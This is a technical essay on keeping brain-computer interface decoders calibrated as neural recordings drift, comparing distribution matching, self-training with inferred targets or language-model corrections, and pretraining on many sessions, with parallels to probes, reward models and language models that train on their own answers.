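Target labels help so much partly because movements are often symmetrical. If left and right movements are equally common, a match that swaps them fits the old distribution as well as the correct match does. The same problem arose in the invented example, where the recordings looked unchanged after both electrodes flipped overnight.

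*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the inputs belonging to each class differ between source and target. A network can match the source and target features and make few errors on the source, yet still fail on the target.

With eight equally common targets in a ring, there are eight rotations that match the ring to itself, 45° apart. If a decoder is otherwise perfect but turns every movement by an angle $\theta$, then

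$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v - v\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v\rVert^2} = 1 - 2(1-\cos\theta) = 2\cos\theta - 1$$

A match scores 0.41 if it is off by one target, −1 if it is off by two, and −3 if it is completely reversed. Such mismatches would produce many negative scores, but Zhao and colleagues' results don't show how many of the failures happened this way.

Choosing the match that changes the recordings least works if the drift is small, but it can fail when the drift is larger. ADAN's correction network starts out barely changing its input, and Cycle-GAN's training penalizes needless changes. Suppose all the preferred directions turn together so that the decoder's output is off by 30°. The correct repair turns them back by 30°, but turning them forward by another 15° also matches the eight targets and is a smaller change. The decoder would then be off by 45°, and its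 $R^2$ would fall from 0.73 to 0.41.

Cycle-GAN's round-trip penalty doesn't rule this out, since reversing any rotation undoes it exactly. Real recordings are less symmetrical than this ring because electrodes don't cover all directions equally and different movements may develop differently over time. A method can use those differences only if they survive the drift. Karpowicz and colleagues note that an earlier method that searched directly for the best rotation fails when the movements are symmetrical.

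### When a perfect match guarantees errors

If the user favours some movements over others, the symmetry disappears, but a change in those preferences creates a new problem. Suppose the user wants to click in 50% of the moments in a click decoder's training data and 90% of those in the new session. If a network transforms both sets of recordings into features with exactly the same distribution, any classifier that uses only these features must flag the same share $s$ of moments in both.

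Let $\pi$ be the true share of positives. If a classifier flags a share $s$, its false alarms minus its misses equal $s-\pi$, so its error rate is at least $|s-\pi|$. Adding the two error rates gives

$$e_P + e_Q \ \ge\ |s-0.5| + |s-0.9| \ \ge\ 0.4$$

A classifier with no errors on the training data flags half of the moments, so it must get at least 40% of the new session wrong, even if the original recordings contained enough information to classify every moment correctly. More unlabelled data or a better network wouldn't help, because the perfect match itself causes these errors.

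An imperfect match does less harm. If the feature distributions differ enough that the flagged shares can differ by up to $\delta$, the same argument gives a minimum of $0.4-\delta$. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* uses information theory to prove a more general trade-off of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

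One could first reweight the old data so that its positives also make up 90%, then match the new recordings to it. This requires knowing the share of positives in the new recordings. Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift estimates that share without new labels, but it assumes that the inputs belonging to each class haven't changed, which is false whenever the recordings need matching.

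The monkey experiments mostly avoid this problem by design. The wrist-force and reaching tasks cycle through eight targets or draw them at random with equal probability, so the mix of movements hardly changes between days. Karpowicz and colleagues say this consistency helped make the recordings similar enough to match. A person who reads email one day and draws the next doesn't have such a consistent mix of movements, so for everyday use it seems safer to match recordings from a short task with a known mix than from whatever the user happened to be doing.

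### Probes, reward models and language models

The error argument applies especially to a probe for harmful prompts. Suppose again that half of its training set is harmful but only one live prompt in 10,000 is. If a developer trained a network to make the distribution of live activations match the training set's, a probe with no errors on the training set would flag half of all live prompts. In a million prompts, it would raise about 500,000 alarms, of which at most 100 would be correct. A higher threshold would help only if the harmful prompts still scored above the many harmless prompts that looked harmful after matching.

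After a model update, the developer can avoid much of this difficulty by running the same prompts through both versions. Each old activation vector is then paired with a new one, which removes the uncertainty about which orientation correctly aligns the two sets.

Researchers have also tried adversarial matching on language models. Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, found that it changed the features of pretrained models but had little effect on their accuracy. They suggest that such models are already fairly robust to changes of domain. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), Wu and Choudhury used distribution matching on reward models, which score a language model's replies by how much people would like them. They had human preferences for one domain and only unlabelled text for another, and matching improved the reward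 model's performance in the new domain. A complete match would be risky here too, because if replies in the new domain are worse on average, making their features look like those from the old domain could hide the difference.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a set of image tests called DomainBed and found that ordinary training on data pooled from several domains, when carefully tuned, did about as well as adversarial matching or any other specialised method tested. The models had no data from the target domain, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from matching when unlabelled target data are available. ALIGN used such data, and its adversarial part reduced errors even though the baseline was also trained on many sessions.

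## Can a decoder keep itself calibrated by learning from its own output?

Distribution matching uses only the recordings, so it can't distinguish the correct repair from others that fit equally well. Self-training also uses the decoder's output. The old decoder predicts what the user intended in each new recording, and the software refits the decoder to these predictions, called pseudo-labels. In tests with people, this has kept decoders accurate for a month or more, but something other than the decoder has to correct the pseudo-labels first.

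Without a correction, refitting achieves nothing. Suppose the software takes the output of an old linear decoder $D_0$ on new recordings $x_t$ and looks for the weights that best reproduce it:

$$\min_D \sum_t \lVert D x_t - D_0 x_t\rVert^2$$

The minimum is zero, and $D = D_0$ reaches it, so the "new" decoder is the old one with all its errors. A cursor decoder can be corrected using the fact that people move the cursor towards things on the screen, and a speech decoder can be corrected using the regularities of language.

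### Inferring the target from the cursor's path

Wilson and colleagues call their method PRI-T, for probabilistic retrospective inference of targets. The user controls the cursor with the old decoder for a few minutes, and the software then infers where he was probably trying to move it.

It does this with a hidden Markov model, which describes a hidden state that changes over time and produces noisy observations. Here the hidden state is the target, and the observations are the cursor's position and the velocity from the old decoder. The model divides the screen into a 20 × 20 grid of 400 possible targets. It assumes that every 20 milliseconds the target stays where it is with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to one of the other 399 squares, each equally likely.

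The model also assumes that the cursor tends to head towards the target. If $\theta$ is the angle between the cursor's velocity and the direction of a proposed target, then at a given distance the probability of $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa\cos\theta}$, a bell curve wrapped around a circle. A larger $\kappa$ means a narrower curve. Near the target, a small change in position can change the angle a lot, so $\kappa$ depends on the distance $d$:

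$$\kappa(d) = \frac{\kappa_0}{1+e^{-\beta(d-d_0)}}$$

Far from the target, $\kappa$ is close to $\kappa_0$. It falls as the distance shrinks, so the model gives less weight to direction near the target. The researchers chose $\beta$ and $d_0$ by trying many values.

These assumptions make the model slow to change its estimate of the target, but still able to change it within a fraction of a second. Staying on one square is about 400,000 times as probable as jumping to any particular other square. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1 and the cursor heads straight for square A, at right angles to the direction of square B. Each step then favours A over B by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. After 13 steps, roughly a quarter of a second, the evidence for A outweighs the low probability of a jump from B.

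A standard procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the most probable sequence of targets $\hat H_t$ for the whole recording. Because it works in hindsight, it can use where the cursor went later to label what the user intended earlier. Another standard procedure gives the probability of each square at each moment, and the software squares the highest of these to get a confidence weight $w_t$. It then fits a new decoder from scratch:

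$$\hat D = \arg\min_D \sum_t w_t\, \lVert (\hat H_t - p_t) - D x_t\rVert^2$$

Here $p_t$ is the cursor's position, so $\hat H_t - p_t$ points from the cursor to the inferred target. A moment when the model is 90% sure gets a weight of 0.81, and one when it is 30% sure gets 0.09. This weighting improved results on T5's recordings but worsened them for T11, the other participant.

An older method, retrospective target inference (RTI), waits until the user selects something and then assumes they had been heading toward it for the last few seconds. PRI-T doesn't need selections, so it can also learn while someone is browsing or hovering over a menu.

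### One large step or many small ones

Wilson and colleagues first compared the methods on pairs of T5's stored sessions, fitting a decoder to the earlier session and recalibrating it on the later one. They scored each method by its $r^2$, the squared correlation between the decoder's output and the direction to the target, divided by the $r^2$ of supervised recalibration. Recentring the firing rates alone reached a median of 0.78. Factor analysis, the adversarial network ADAN and PRI-T reached 0.89 to 0.91. Averaging the outputs of PRI-T and factor analysis gave 0.96, so the two methods probably make partly different errors.

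These figures come from the easier cases, 239 pairs that the researchers selected because recentring alone already gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.15. Across all the pairs, every method did badly when the sessions were far apart, and all seemed to fail completely once the angle between the old and new decoders' weights passed roughly 90°. This makes sense for PRI-T, because the path of a cursor driven by a useless decoder contains no information about the target.

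The alternative is to recalibrate every day, starting from the previous day's decoder. Wilson and colleagues tested this in their 60-day simulation of drift, in which tuning turns by about 24° a day. At that rate, a day-old decoder is still good enough to produce useful labels.

| Method | Seconds per target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Day-0 decoder, only its speed readjusted | 9.57 |
| Factor analysis, matched directly to day 0 | 8.58 |
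| RTI, one update from the day-0 decoder | 8.37 |
| PRI-T, one update from the day-0 decoder | 7.91 |
| RTI, chained daily | 1.78 |
| PRI-T, chained daily | 1.50 |
| Supervised recalibration, daily | 1.54 |

Trials ended after ten seconds, so with the day-0 decoder the simulated user rarely reached a target in time. The difference between chained PRI-T and supervised recalibration wasn't statistically significant. With 80 seconds of cursor control a day instead of 400, chained PRI-T was still about as good as supervised recalibration after 30 days. RTI was more fragile because when the simulated signals were weak, the user reached fewer targets and RTI had fewer selections to learn from.

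Chaining helped factor analysis too, but reaching each target still took about twice as long as with supervised recalibration, and in some runs the cursor became uncontrollable. To find out why, the researchers let chained factor analysis run until its decoder was at least 70° off, then continued for five days with each method. Factor analysis couldn't remove the existing error however much data it had, while PRI-T and RTI removed much of it.

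The methods differ in what they compare new recordings with. Chained factor analysis finds the rotation from today's recordings to yesterday's and combines it with all the earlier rotations. An error in yesterday's result can't be detected from today's data. If each day adds an independent error of about 5°, the typical total after 60 days is $5\sqrt{60}$, or about 39°. PRI-T refits the decoder to positions on the screen, which don't drift. If each refit adds a new error of 5° but removes half of the error it inherits, the typical error levels off at $5/\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or about 5.8°.

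The simulation favoured chaining because its drift was steady. Wilson and colleagues chose steady drift because they expected future implants with many more electrodes to drift more smoothly. But an array that suddenly shifts in the tissue could cause a month's worth of change overnight, leaving the decoder no small changes to follow.

### Why it helps that the user can see the cursor

PRI-T failed on stored recordings when the decoder was far off, yet in the simulation it recovered from an error of 70°. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to the closed loop, in which the user sees the cursor going wrong and corrects it.

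Suppose the decoder turns every intended movement by an angle $\varphi$, and the user always aims straight at the target from wherever the cursor now is. If the cursor moves at speed $s$, its distance $r$ from the target changes at the rate

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -s\cos\varphi$$

At 60° the cursor spirals in and takes twice as long as it should, but it arrives. At 90° it circles the target for ever, and beyond that it moves away. So for any error below 90°, the path ends in the right place even though the direction was wrong at every moment along the way. The endpoint gives the software a correct label for recordings that the decoder misread. (This $\varphi$ is an angle on the screen, not between sets of weights.)

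In stored recordings, the user was correcting a cursor driven by the decoder he had at the time, so he can't respond to the errors of the decoder being tested. Comparisons on stored data may therefore underrate self-training, which can benefit from the user's corrections in live use.

PRI-T was also part of the four-week live test in which T5 used his day-0 decoder with only its offset corrected. He moved to random targets, alternating between blocks with that decoder, PRI-T and factor analysis, with no supervised recalibration after day 0. PRI-T was consistently the fastest, and its advantage was largest when his tuning differed most from day 0. Factor analysis often did no better than the offset-corrected decoder. In second-week tests where T5 couldn't see the decoder's output, PRI-T's correlation with the intended direction was on average 0.14 higher than factor analysis's, an 81% improvement.

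The live test shows that chained PRI-T can work in a person, but it doesn't show why PRI-T did better than factor analysis. PRI-T started each session from its latest decoder, while factor analysis always matched the recordings to day 0, so part of PRI-T's advantage may have come from chaining. The test also had no supervised decoder for comparison, so it's unclear whether PRI-T is as good in T5 as it was in the simulation. And T5 was moving to targets the computer displayed, even though PRI-T wasn't given their locations.

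To study more natural use, the researchers trained new decoders on three sessions in which T11 wrote emails, browsed the web and read e-books. They used inferred targets for training and tested the decoders on separate tasks with known targets. PRI-T generally did better than RTI with less than about 20 minutes of data. With more data, PRI-T came closer to supervised training but didn't match it. The researchers had chosen sessions in which T11 already had reasonable control, so the targets were inferred from a cursor that mostly went where he wanted.

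### How fast errors can build up

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analyses chained self-training for classifiers. A classifier learns from labelled source data, then receives $T$ batches of unlabelled data, each slightly different from the last. The current classifier labels each batch, and the next classifier trains on those labels.

The argument depends on the margin, the distance between the examples and the boundary that separates the classes. Suppose all examples lie at least $1/R$ from the boundary and each moves by less than that before the next batch. Then none crosses the boundary, so the old classifier labels them all correctly. Training on these labels finds a boundary with a wide margin again, so the same argument applies to the next batch. If the classes stay separable and data are unlimited, a classifier that starts with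 no errors never makes any.

If some examples start on the wrong side or too close to the boundary, errors can multiply. Let $\alpha_0$ be the initial loss, which counts 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for an answer that is right by a full margin and something in between for a narrow success. Let $\rho$ be the furthest any example moves in one step. With unlimited data, Kumar and colleagues' bound on the final loss is

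$$\left(\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\right)^{T+1}\alpha_0$$

If each step is half as large as the margin, the factor in brackets is 4. An initial loss of 0.1% could then grow to 26% after three steps, and the bound exceeds 100% after four. The bound assumes that class proportions don't change. Kumar and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows exponentially even with unlimited data, so the exponential growth isn't just the result of a loose estimate.

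Self-training can make a model worse even when the data haven't drifted. Kumar and colleagues show that one round on the original distribution can double the loss, although without drift the loss grows at most linearly over many rounds. It therefore makes sense not to update a decoder while it still works.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, later proved a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying:

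$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the source error, $\Delta$ is the average distance between successive distributions and $n$ is the number of examples in each batch. The term $T\Delta$ is the total length of the path from source to target, so a detour raises the error bound. This bound is much better than Kumar and colleagues' for long chains, but it grows with the distance travelled even when the classes are perfectly separable, a case in which theirs stays at zero.

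The formula also implies that updating more often isn't always better. If a fixed number $N$ of recordings is split evenly across $T$ steps, then $n = N/T$ and the second error term becomes $T^{3/2}/\sqrt N$, which grows with $T$. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on four data sets, the error fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

Two experiments by Kumar and colleagues show how much the order of the data can matter. One used images of handwritten digits that gradually rotated from upright to about 60°. The other used American yearbook portraits, which the classifier had to sort by gender. The labeled portraits were from 1905–1935, and the target period was 1969–1973.

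| Training | Digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training directly on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training on each batch in order | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two rows use the same intermediate images, so the large gain on the digits comes from taking them in order. The gain also depended on regularisation, which here discourages the network from simply reproducing its old behaviour, and on hard labels, which record only the chosen class and not the classifier's uncertainty. In a similar run that scored 83.8% on the digits, removing the regularisation lowered accuracy to 45.8%, and using soft labels lowered it to 44.1%. Soft labels have the same weakness as the uncorrected cursor decoder, because the old classifier already fits them perfectly.

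Gradual self-training doesn't help when the share of shifted inputs grows slowly but each input shifts all at once. Kumar and colleagues tested this with digits that were either nearly upright or rotated by about 55–60°, slowly increasing the share of rotated ones. Gradual self-training scored 33.5%, about the same as self-training directly on the target data, because no image was only slightly different from those the classifier could already classify. A chatbot would have a similar problem if new users brought an unfamiliar kind of request, even if their numbers grew slowly.

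### When language supplies the labels

When a person is writing or speaking, there is no target on a screen to show what they intended, but most sequences of letters aren't sentences, which can help the software infer it. Suppose T5 imagines writing "I want water" and the decoder reads "I wamt water". A language model corrects the word, and the software can then use the brain activity behind the misread letter as a new example of "n".

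*Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) used this idea in a method called CORP. T5 attempted to write sentences by hand, and a recurrent network gave probabilities for each character. A simple language model turned these into words, and a larger one, GPT-2 XL, chose among the candidate sentences. After each sentence, the software trained the network on the corrected text, mixing in older data so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned. An update took about nine seconds, while T5 needed 36 seconds on average to write a sentence.

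In roughly monthly sessions over 403 days, the decoder got 6.2% of words wrong with CORP and 26.5% without recalibration. Fan and colleagues later compared more methods on the stored recordings, using better settings for CORP. The word error rate was 3.7% with CORP, 2.1% with training on the true sentences, and 23% with factor analysis, which did no better than leaving the decoder unchanged. They suggest that factor analysis did poorly because handwriting involves more independent patterns of brain activity than cursor control, which makes it harder to match.

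CORP needed the language model's corrections. When the network trained on its own uncorrected text, 19.2% of characters were wrong, compared with 4.8% for full CORP. Removing the old data from full CORP raised the error only to 6.4%, and freezing the main network while training only a small input layer for each day raised it to 7.0%. The second result suggests that a simple transformation of the input could correct most of the drift but not all.

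T5 was copying ordinary English sentences, which a language model handles well. Surnames and medical terms might be harder, because the model could replace them with more common words and the decoder would then train on the wrong letters. When Fan and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels, the retrained network's errors rose almost in proportion to the corruption.

*Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to speech, using T12's stored recordings. This version, DietCORP, keeps no old data. It makes 64 copies of each new recording, blanks out different stretches of time in each, and trains the decoder to produce the language model's sentence from every copy. After each sentence, it makes one small update to the input layer, which takes 18 milliseconds.

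| Training and test days | Word errors without adaptation | Word errors with DietCORP |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days of training, next 5 recorded test days | 24–32% | 23–24% |
| 12 days of training, next 8 recorded test days | 31–65% | 27–31% |

Labels with a quarter of their words wrong can still keep a decoder calibrated, probably in part because the decoder learns sounds, and a wrong word often shares most of its sounds with the right one. Zhang and colleagues warn that once too many sounds are wrong, the language model's sentences become systematically wrong too, and each update makes the next labels worse. This may have happened in their test with T15's recordings, where the decoder was of little use by day 86 despite adapting with DietCORP.

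T15 has had much better results at home. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that his speech decoder sustained 97.5% accuracy beyond eight months after the implant. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he and one of the researchers describe nearly two years of almost daily use, with stable accuracy and no extensive daily recalibration. These results don't show that self-training alone is enough, because he still calibrates his cursor decoder every day with known targets, and Card and colleagues also had him rate the accuracy of decoded sentences. A system could use such ratings to train only on sentences the user has confirmed. Nature Asia (2026) cautions that the study had one participant and that achieving consistently high accuracy in natural conversation needs further work.

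### Language models that train on their own answers

A language model can also train on unlabelled questions it receives in use. In a common version, the model answers each question many times, and the software takes the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then makes replies that end in this answer more likely.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts. If the other attempts are spread over many different wrong answers, the vote picks the right answer, and training can raise its share towards 100%. But if 45% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote picks that one, and training can push the share of right answers towards zero. So the method improves a model only if the right answer is already the most common one on enough questions. Similarly, a decoder can learn from its own output only if the cursor already heads roughly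 towards its target.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the questions from the AIME 2024 competition without the answers, rewarding replies that matched the model's most common answer. Accuracy on those questions rose from about 13% to 40%. The paper points out that even when the most common answer is wrong, some of the feedback is correct. If 15% of replies give that wrong answer and 5% give the right one, the other 80% are wrong and correctly get no reward, but every rewarded reply is also wrong.

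Longer training can undo the gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers at first rivalled training on true answers, but later favoured answers that were confident and wrong. Because the reward measures agreement, a model can maximise it by giving the same answer to every question.

Some of the gains may also have little to do with the labels. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model from the same family as Zuo and colleagues' and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. Rewards based on majority votes raised its accuracy by 27.1 percentage points and rewards based on true answers by 29.1, but random rewards still raised it by 21.4. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families. The training probably brought out skills that this family already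 had, so a test of self-training should include random rewards as a control and more than one family of models.

A majority vote is a weaker source of labels than a target on a screen, because it comes entirely from the model being trained. The target's position doesn't depend on the decoder, and the language model that corrects T5's handwriting learned from text, so changes in his electrodes don't affect it. For a chatbot that writes code, running tests could supply similarly independent labels, if the tests check what the user wants, and a proof checker could do the same for formal mathematics. A user who corrects a reply resembles T5 steering the cursor back, although users may also accept a bad answer because they like it. A contract summary may have no outside check except a person who reads both the summary and the contract.

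An outside source matters most under concept shift. If a model trained before 2023 answers a thousand times that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, its unanimous answer is still the wrong label. A current web page could supply the right one.

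## Does training on more varied data remove the need to adapt?

Distribution matching and self-training both adapt after the signals have drifted. The alternative is to train one decoder on so many past sessions that future recordings resemble some of them, without changing it afterward. This makes decoders last longer and shortens recalibration, but so far it hasn't removed the need to adapt. Even the best recent decoders do much better with a little data from the new day.

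### One decoder for hundreds of days

Implanted arrays produce months of recordings that most decoders never use. In *Making brain–machine interfaces robust to future neural variability*, Sussillo, Stavisky and colleagues (2016) trained one recurrent network for each of two monkeys, using 154 days of data from one and 250 from the other, spread over two to three years. On held-out trials from those days, the squared correlation between decoded and true hand velocity was 0.81 and 0.84. A Kalman filter, a standard linear decoder, scored 0.57 and 0.52 even when refitted on each day's data. Training the filter on the same months of data as the network didn't help (0.56 and 0.46).

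A linear decoder can learn only one mapping from activity to movement, so it has to average over the days. Suppose electrode A fires fast for "right" in some sessions and for "left" in others. Electrode B doesn't respond to direction, but it fires fast in the first kind of session and slowly in the second. Let $a$ and $b$ be +1 when the electrode fires fast and −1 when it fires slowly. The intended direction, with +1 for right, is then

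$$v = ab$$

If both kinds of session are equally common, neither $a$ nor $b$ correlates with $v$, and the best linear decoder always outputs zero. A decoder that can multiply its inputs is right every time. The network that Sussillo and colleagues chose can do this, because its inputs alter its internal weights. But it needs a signal in the recording, like electrode B's, that shows which kind of session it is. Without that signal, a fixed decoder can't choose the right mapping, however much old data it was trained on.

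For a harder test, the researchers left the most recent several months of data out of training and had the monkeys control a cursor live. A Kalman filter trained on the last day before the gap failed completely in 10 of 12 sessions, while the network was usable in all 12. One monkey hit about twice as many targets per minute with the network as with a Kalman filter trained on all the days before the gap. For the other monkey, the network's 32% advantage wasn't statistically significant.

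The researchers also silenced the most informative electrodes, which had never happened in the training data. The network lost little accuracy without the best three electrodes in one monkey or the best five in the other. The variety of old sessions wasn't the cause, because more days of data added no further protection against lost electrodes when the researchers randomly scaled the firing rates up and down during training. For natural drift, however, the number of days mattered more than this perturbation.

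### Neurons as an unordered set

That network has a fixed input for each electrode, so it has trouble if an electrode picks up a new neuron. Le, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SPINT*, treat the recorded units as an unordered set instead. On a new day, their decoder first works out an identity for each unit from a few unlabelled trials:

$$E_i = \psi\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi(C_{i,m})\Big)$$

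Here $C_{i,m}$ is the activity of unit $i$ in calibration trial $m$, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are small networks shared by all units. The decoder adds this identity to the unit's recent activity $X_i$ and combines the units by attention, which in simplified form is

$$\hat y = \sum_i \alpha_i\, V(X_i + E_i)$$

The matrix $V$ is learned, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and depend on each unit's activity and identity. Because the decoder sums over units, it accepts any number of them in any order. At each training step, the software removes a random share of the units so that the decoder can't rely on particular ones. In one monkey's data, removing 80% of the units lowered $R^2$ only from 0.66 to 0.52.

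SPINT needs no labels or retraining, but it still needs a recording from the new day. A unit's activity may not show what it responds to, because its preferred direction can change while its firing statistics stay the same. *Association profile conditioning in a set-temporal transformer for cross-session intracortical motor decoding* (Zhang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds four numbers per unit, calculated from a few labelled trials. For movements in a plane, these are the unit's baseline, its response strength and the two coefficients that give its preferred direction. All the network's weights stay frozen.

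With 32 labelled trials, the four numbers raised $R^2$ from 0.40 to 0.78 in one monkey and from 0.58 to 0.81 in another. Assigning the numbers to the wrong units reduced both scores to about zero. With eight trials, the decoder still scored 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0.64 and 0.47 for a recurrent network fine-tuned on the same trials.

### How much does a little new data help?

FALCON (Few-shot Algorithms for Consistent Neural Decoding) is a public benchmark for decoders that have to work on days after those they were trained on. Three of its data sets cover movement: a monkey's muscle activity while grasping objects (M1), a monkey's finger velocity (M2), and a person's attempts to move a robotic arm (H1). Developers train on the earlier, "held-in" days, and a server scores their decoders on private recordings from later, "held-out" days. Each data set keeps the same subject and task throughout,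 so the held-out days test drift, not new subjects or new kinds of movement. M2 has four held-in and four held-out days, and developers get only the first 10% of each held-out session for calibration.

*NeuroLens* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results on M2 from a single decoder, using a network trained to predict its own future internal states. The table combines these results with those reported by Le and colleagues and by Zhang, Mo and colleagues, and gives the best $R^2$ of any single decoder.

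| Data from the held-out day | M1 | M2 | H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A short recording without labels | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| A short recording with labels | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Much more labelled data | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On M2, a short labelled recording raised the score from 0.16 to 0.53, and an unlabelled recording alone gave three quarters of that gain. On H1, most of the gain required labels. An ensemble of two kinds of network reached 0.60 on M2 with the same labelled recording.

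The top row isn't a fair test of variety. Its M1 and H1 scores come from a linear filter that Le and colleagues describe as fitted on a single session, and M2 has only four days of training data, while Sussillo and colleagues had hundreds of days. SPINT's scores rose as it trained on more days and were highest with all of them, so a longer benchmark might show a smaller gap. All these scores come from stored recordings, not live use.

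### Pretraining on other animals and tasks

Another way to get variety is to pool data from many subjects. Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models*, pretrained decoders on 140 sessions of monkeys reaching for targets, with 24,504 units in total. Each unit has its own learned vector, so the decoder can't run on a new session until someone has fitted new vectors to labelled data. The researchers either fitted only these vectors (and one for the session) or went on to fine-tune the whole network. These are the $R^2$ scores for one version of their decoder:

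| New session | Trained on that session only | Pretrained, new vectors only | Pretrained, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar monkey, 2016 | 0.955 | 0.958 | 0.959 |
| Familiar monkey, 2010 | 0.793 | 0.782 | 0.815 |
| New monkey, targets in a ring | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.902 |
| New monkey, random targets | 0.769 | 0.752 | 0.772 |
| New data set | 0.816 | 0.794 | 0.865 |

Pretraining followed by full fine-tuning always improved the score, but usually by about 0.02 or less. When the shared weights were frozen, four of the five scores were lower than those of a decoder that had not been trained on any other session. But pretraining on monkey data did improve the decoding of a person's imagined handwriting.

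The network's design may matter more than the pretraining. In *RPNT*, Fang, Canfield and colleagues (2026) tested a different transformer on the new monkey with random targets. It scored 0.836 without pretraining, well above the 0.772 in the table, and 0.852 with pretraining.

The largest of these efforts is NDT3, which Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues pretrained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans (*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, 2025). It improved decoding on eight tasks. A poster on the same model, *Neural Data Transformer 3*, reports an advantage over training from scratch with up to 90 minutes of new data, so its main use may be to shorten calibration. Ye and colleagues think further scaling is unlikely to overcome the variability of the sensors. It is also unclear whether every added session is useful, and *Not All Sessions Are Equal* (2025) points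 out that earlier pretraining studies seldom analysed this in detail.

### Do robust decoders only delay recalibration?

Wilson and colleagues write that intrinsically robust decoders are promising but "only delay" the need for recalibration. They make this claim in their introduction and don't test it against a decoder trained on many sessions.

If drift is a random walk, as in their simulation, they are right, because the drift would soon move far from all the old data. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, which is 0.05 for the 384 weights of T5's decoder. Even with 1,000 unrelated past days stored, the closest would have a similarity of only about 0.17 to a new day.

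Real drift seems to be less severe than that. In Sussillo and colleagues' monkeys, the session most similar to a given day's was usually close to it in time, but occasionally came from long before or after. T5's brain activity also moved back towards its original state after four weeks. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* includes a person who used a fixed decoder over 142 days, although the decoder's performance varied.

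Decoders like SPINT also depend less on new days resembling the training days. The cosine model describes each unit with only three numbers, and a few thousand units cover the likely combinations of those numbers well, even if no two days ever have the same 192 units. The decoder therefore needs training data that includes similar units, but they don't have to come from the same day. Identifying each unit's tuning on a new day still takes new recordings and sometimes labels, so I expect recalibration to shrink to a short measurement of each unit rather than disappear.

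### Variety, size or training method?

The first good evidence on this question came from image classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary images are usually also more accurate on shifted ones, so one accuracy can be predicted from the other. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images in 2021, did not fit this pattern. CLIP and a standard classifier both scored 76% on ordinary photographs, but on sketches CLIP scored 60% and the standard classifier scored 25%.

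Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared possible causes of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift, including the captions, the training loss and the amount of data, and concluded that the main cause was the variety of the training images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) then trained CLIP models only on photographs, leaving out drawings and other renditions. They found that much of CLIP's success on renditions had depended on similar examples in its training data.

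Language models show a similar pattern. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues studied how a model's loss on its pretraining text relates to its loss on other text. The relation depended mostly on the pretraining data and the tokenizer. Model size and architecture had little effect on it, although larger models still do better on both kinds of text.

Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, tested adding a small specialist collection to pretraining instead of saving it for fine-tuning. In fields far from ordinary web text, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way did better than a conventionally pretrained one with 3 billion. The company has an interest in this result, but it is consistent with the other findings.

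Larger models can even do worse when data are scarce. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, attached different pretrained models to the same kind of neural encoder to turn T15's brain activity into text. A speech-recognition model with 244 million parameters did best, getting 6.8% of words wrong. A larger version of the same speech model, with 1.55 billion parameters, got 14.6% wrong, and a text model with 8 billion got 10.5% wrong at best.

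The researchers also trained their decoder on the first 15 or 18 days of recordings and tested it on later days. An overfitted version got worse faster over time, probably because it had learned details peculiar to the training days. But the study varied the size of the text model, not the variety of the recordings, and the researchers built their system around the model that performed best. They acknowledge that larger data sets might change the conclusion.

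Some training methods work partly by adding variety that the recordings lack. Sussillo and colleagues perturb firing rates, for example, and SPINT removes units at random. These methods are most useful for changes that a developer can foresee and simulate, such as a dead electrode.

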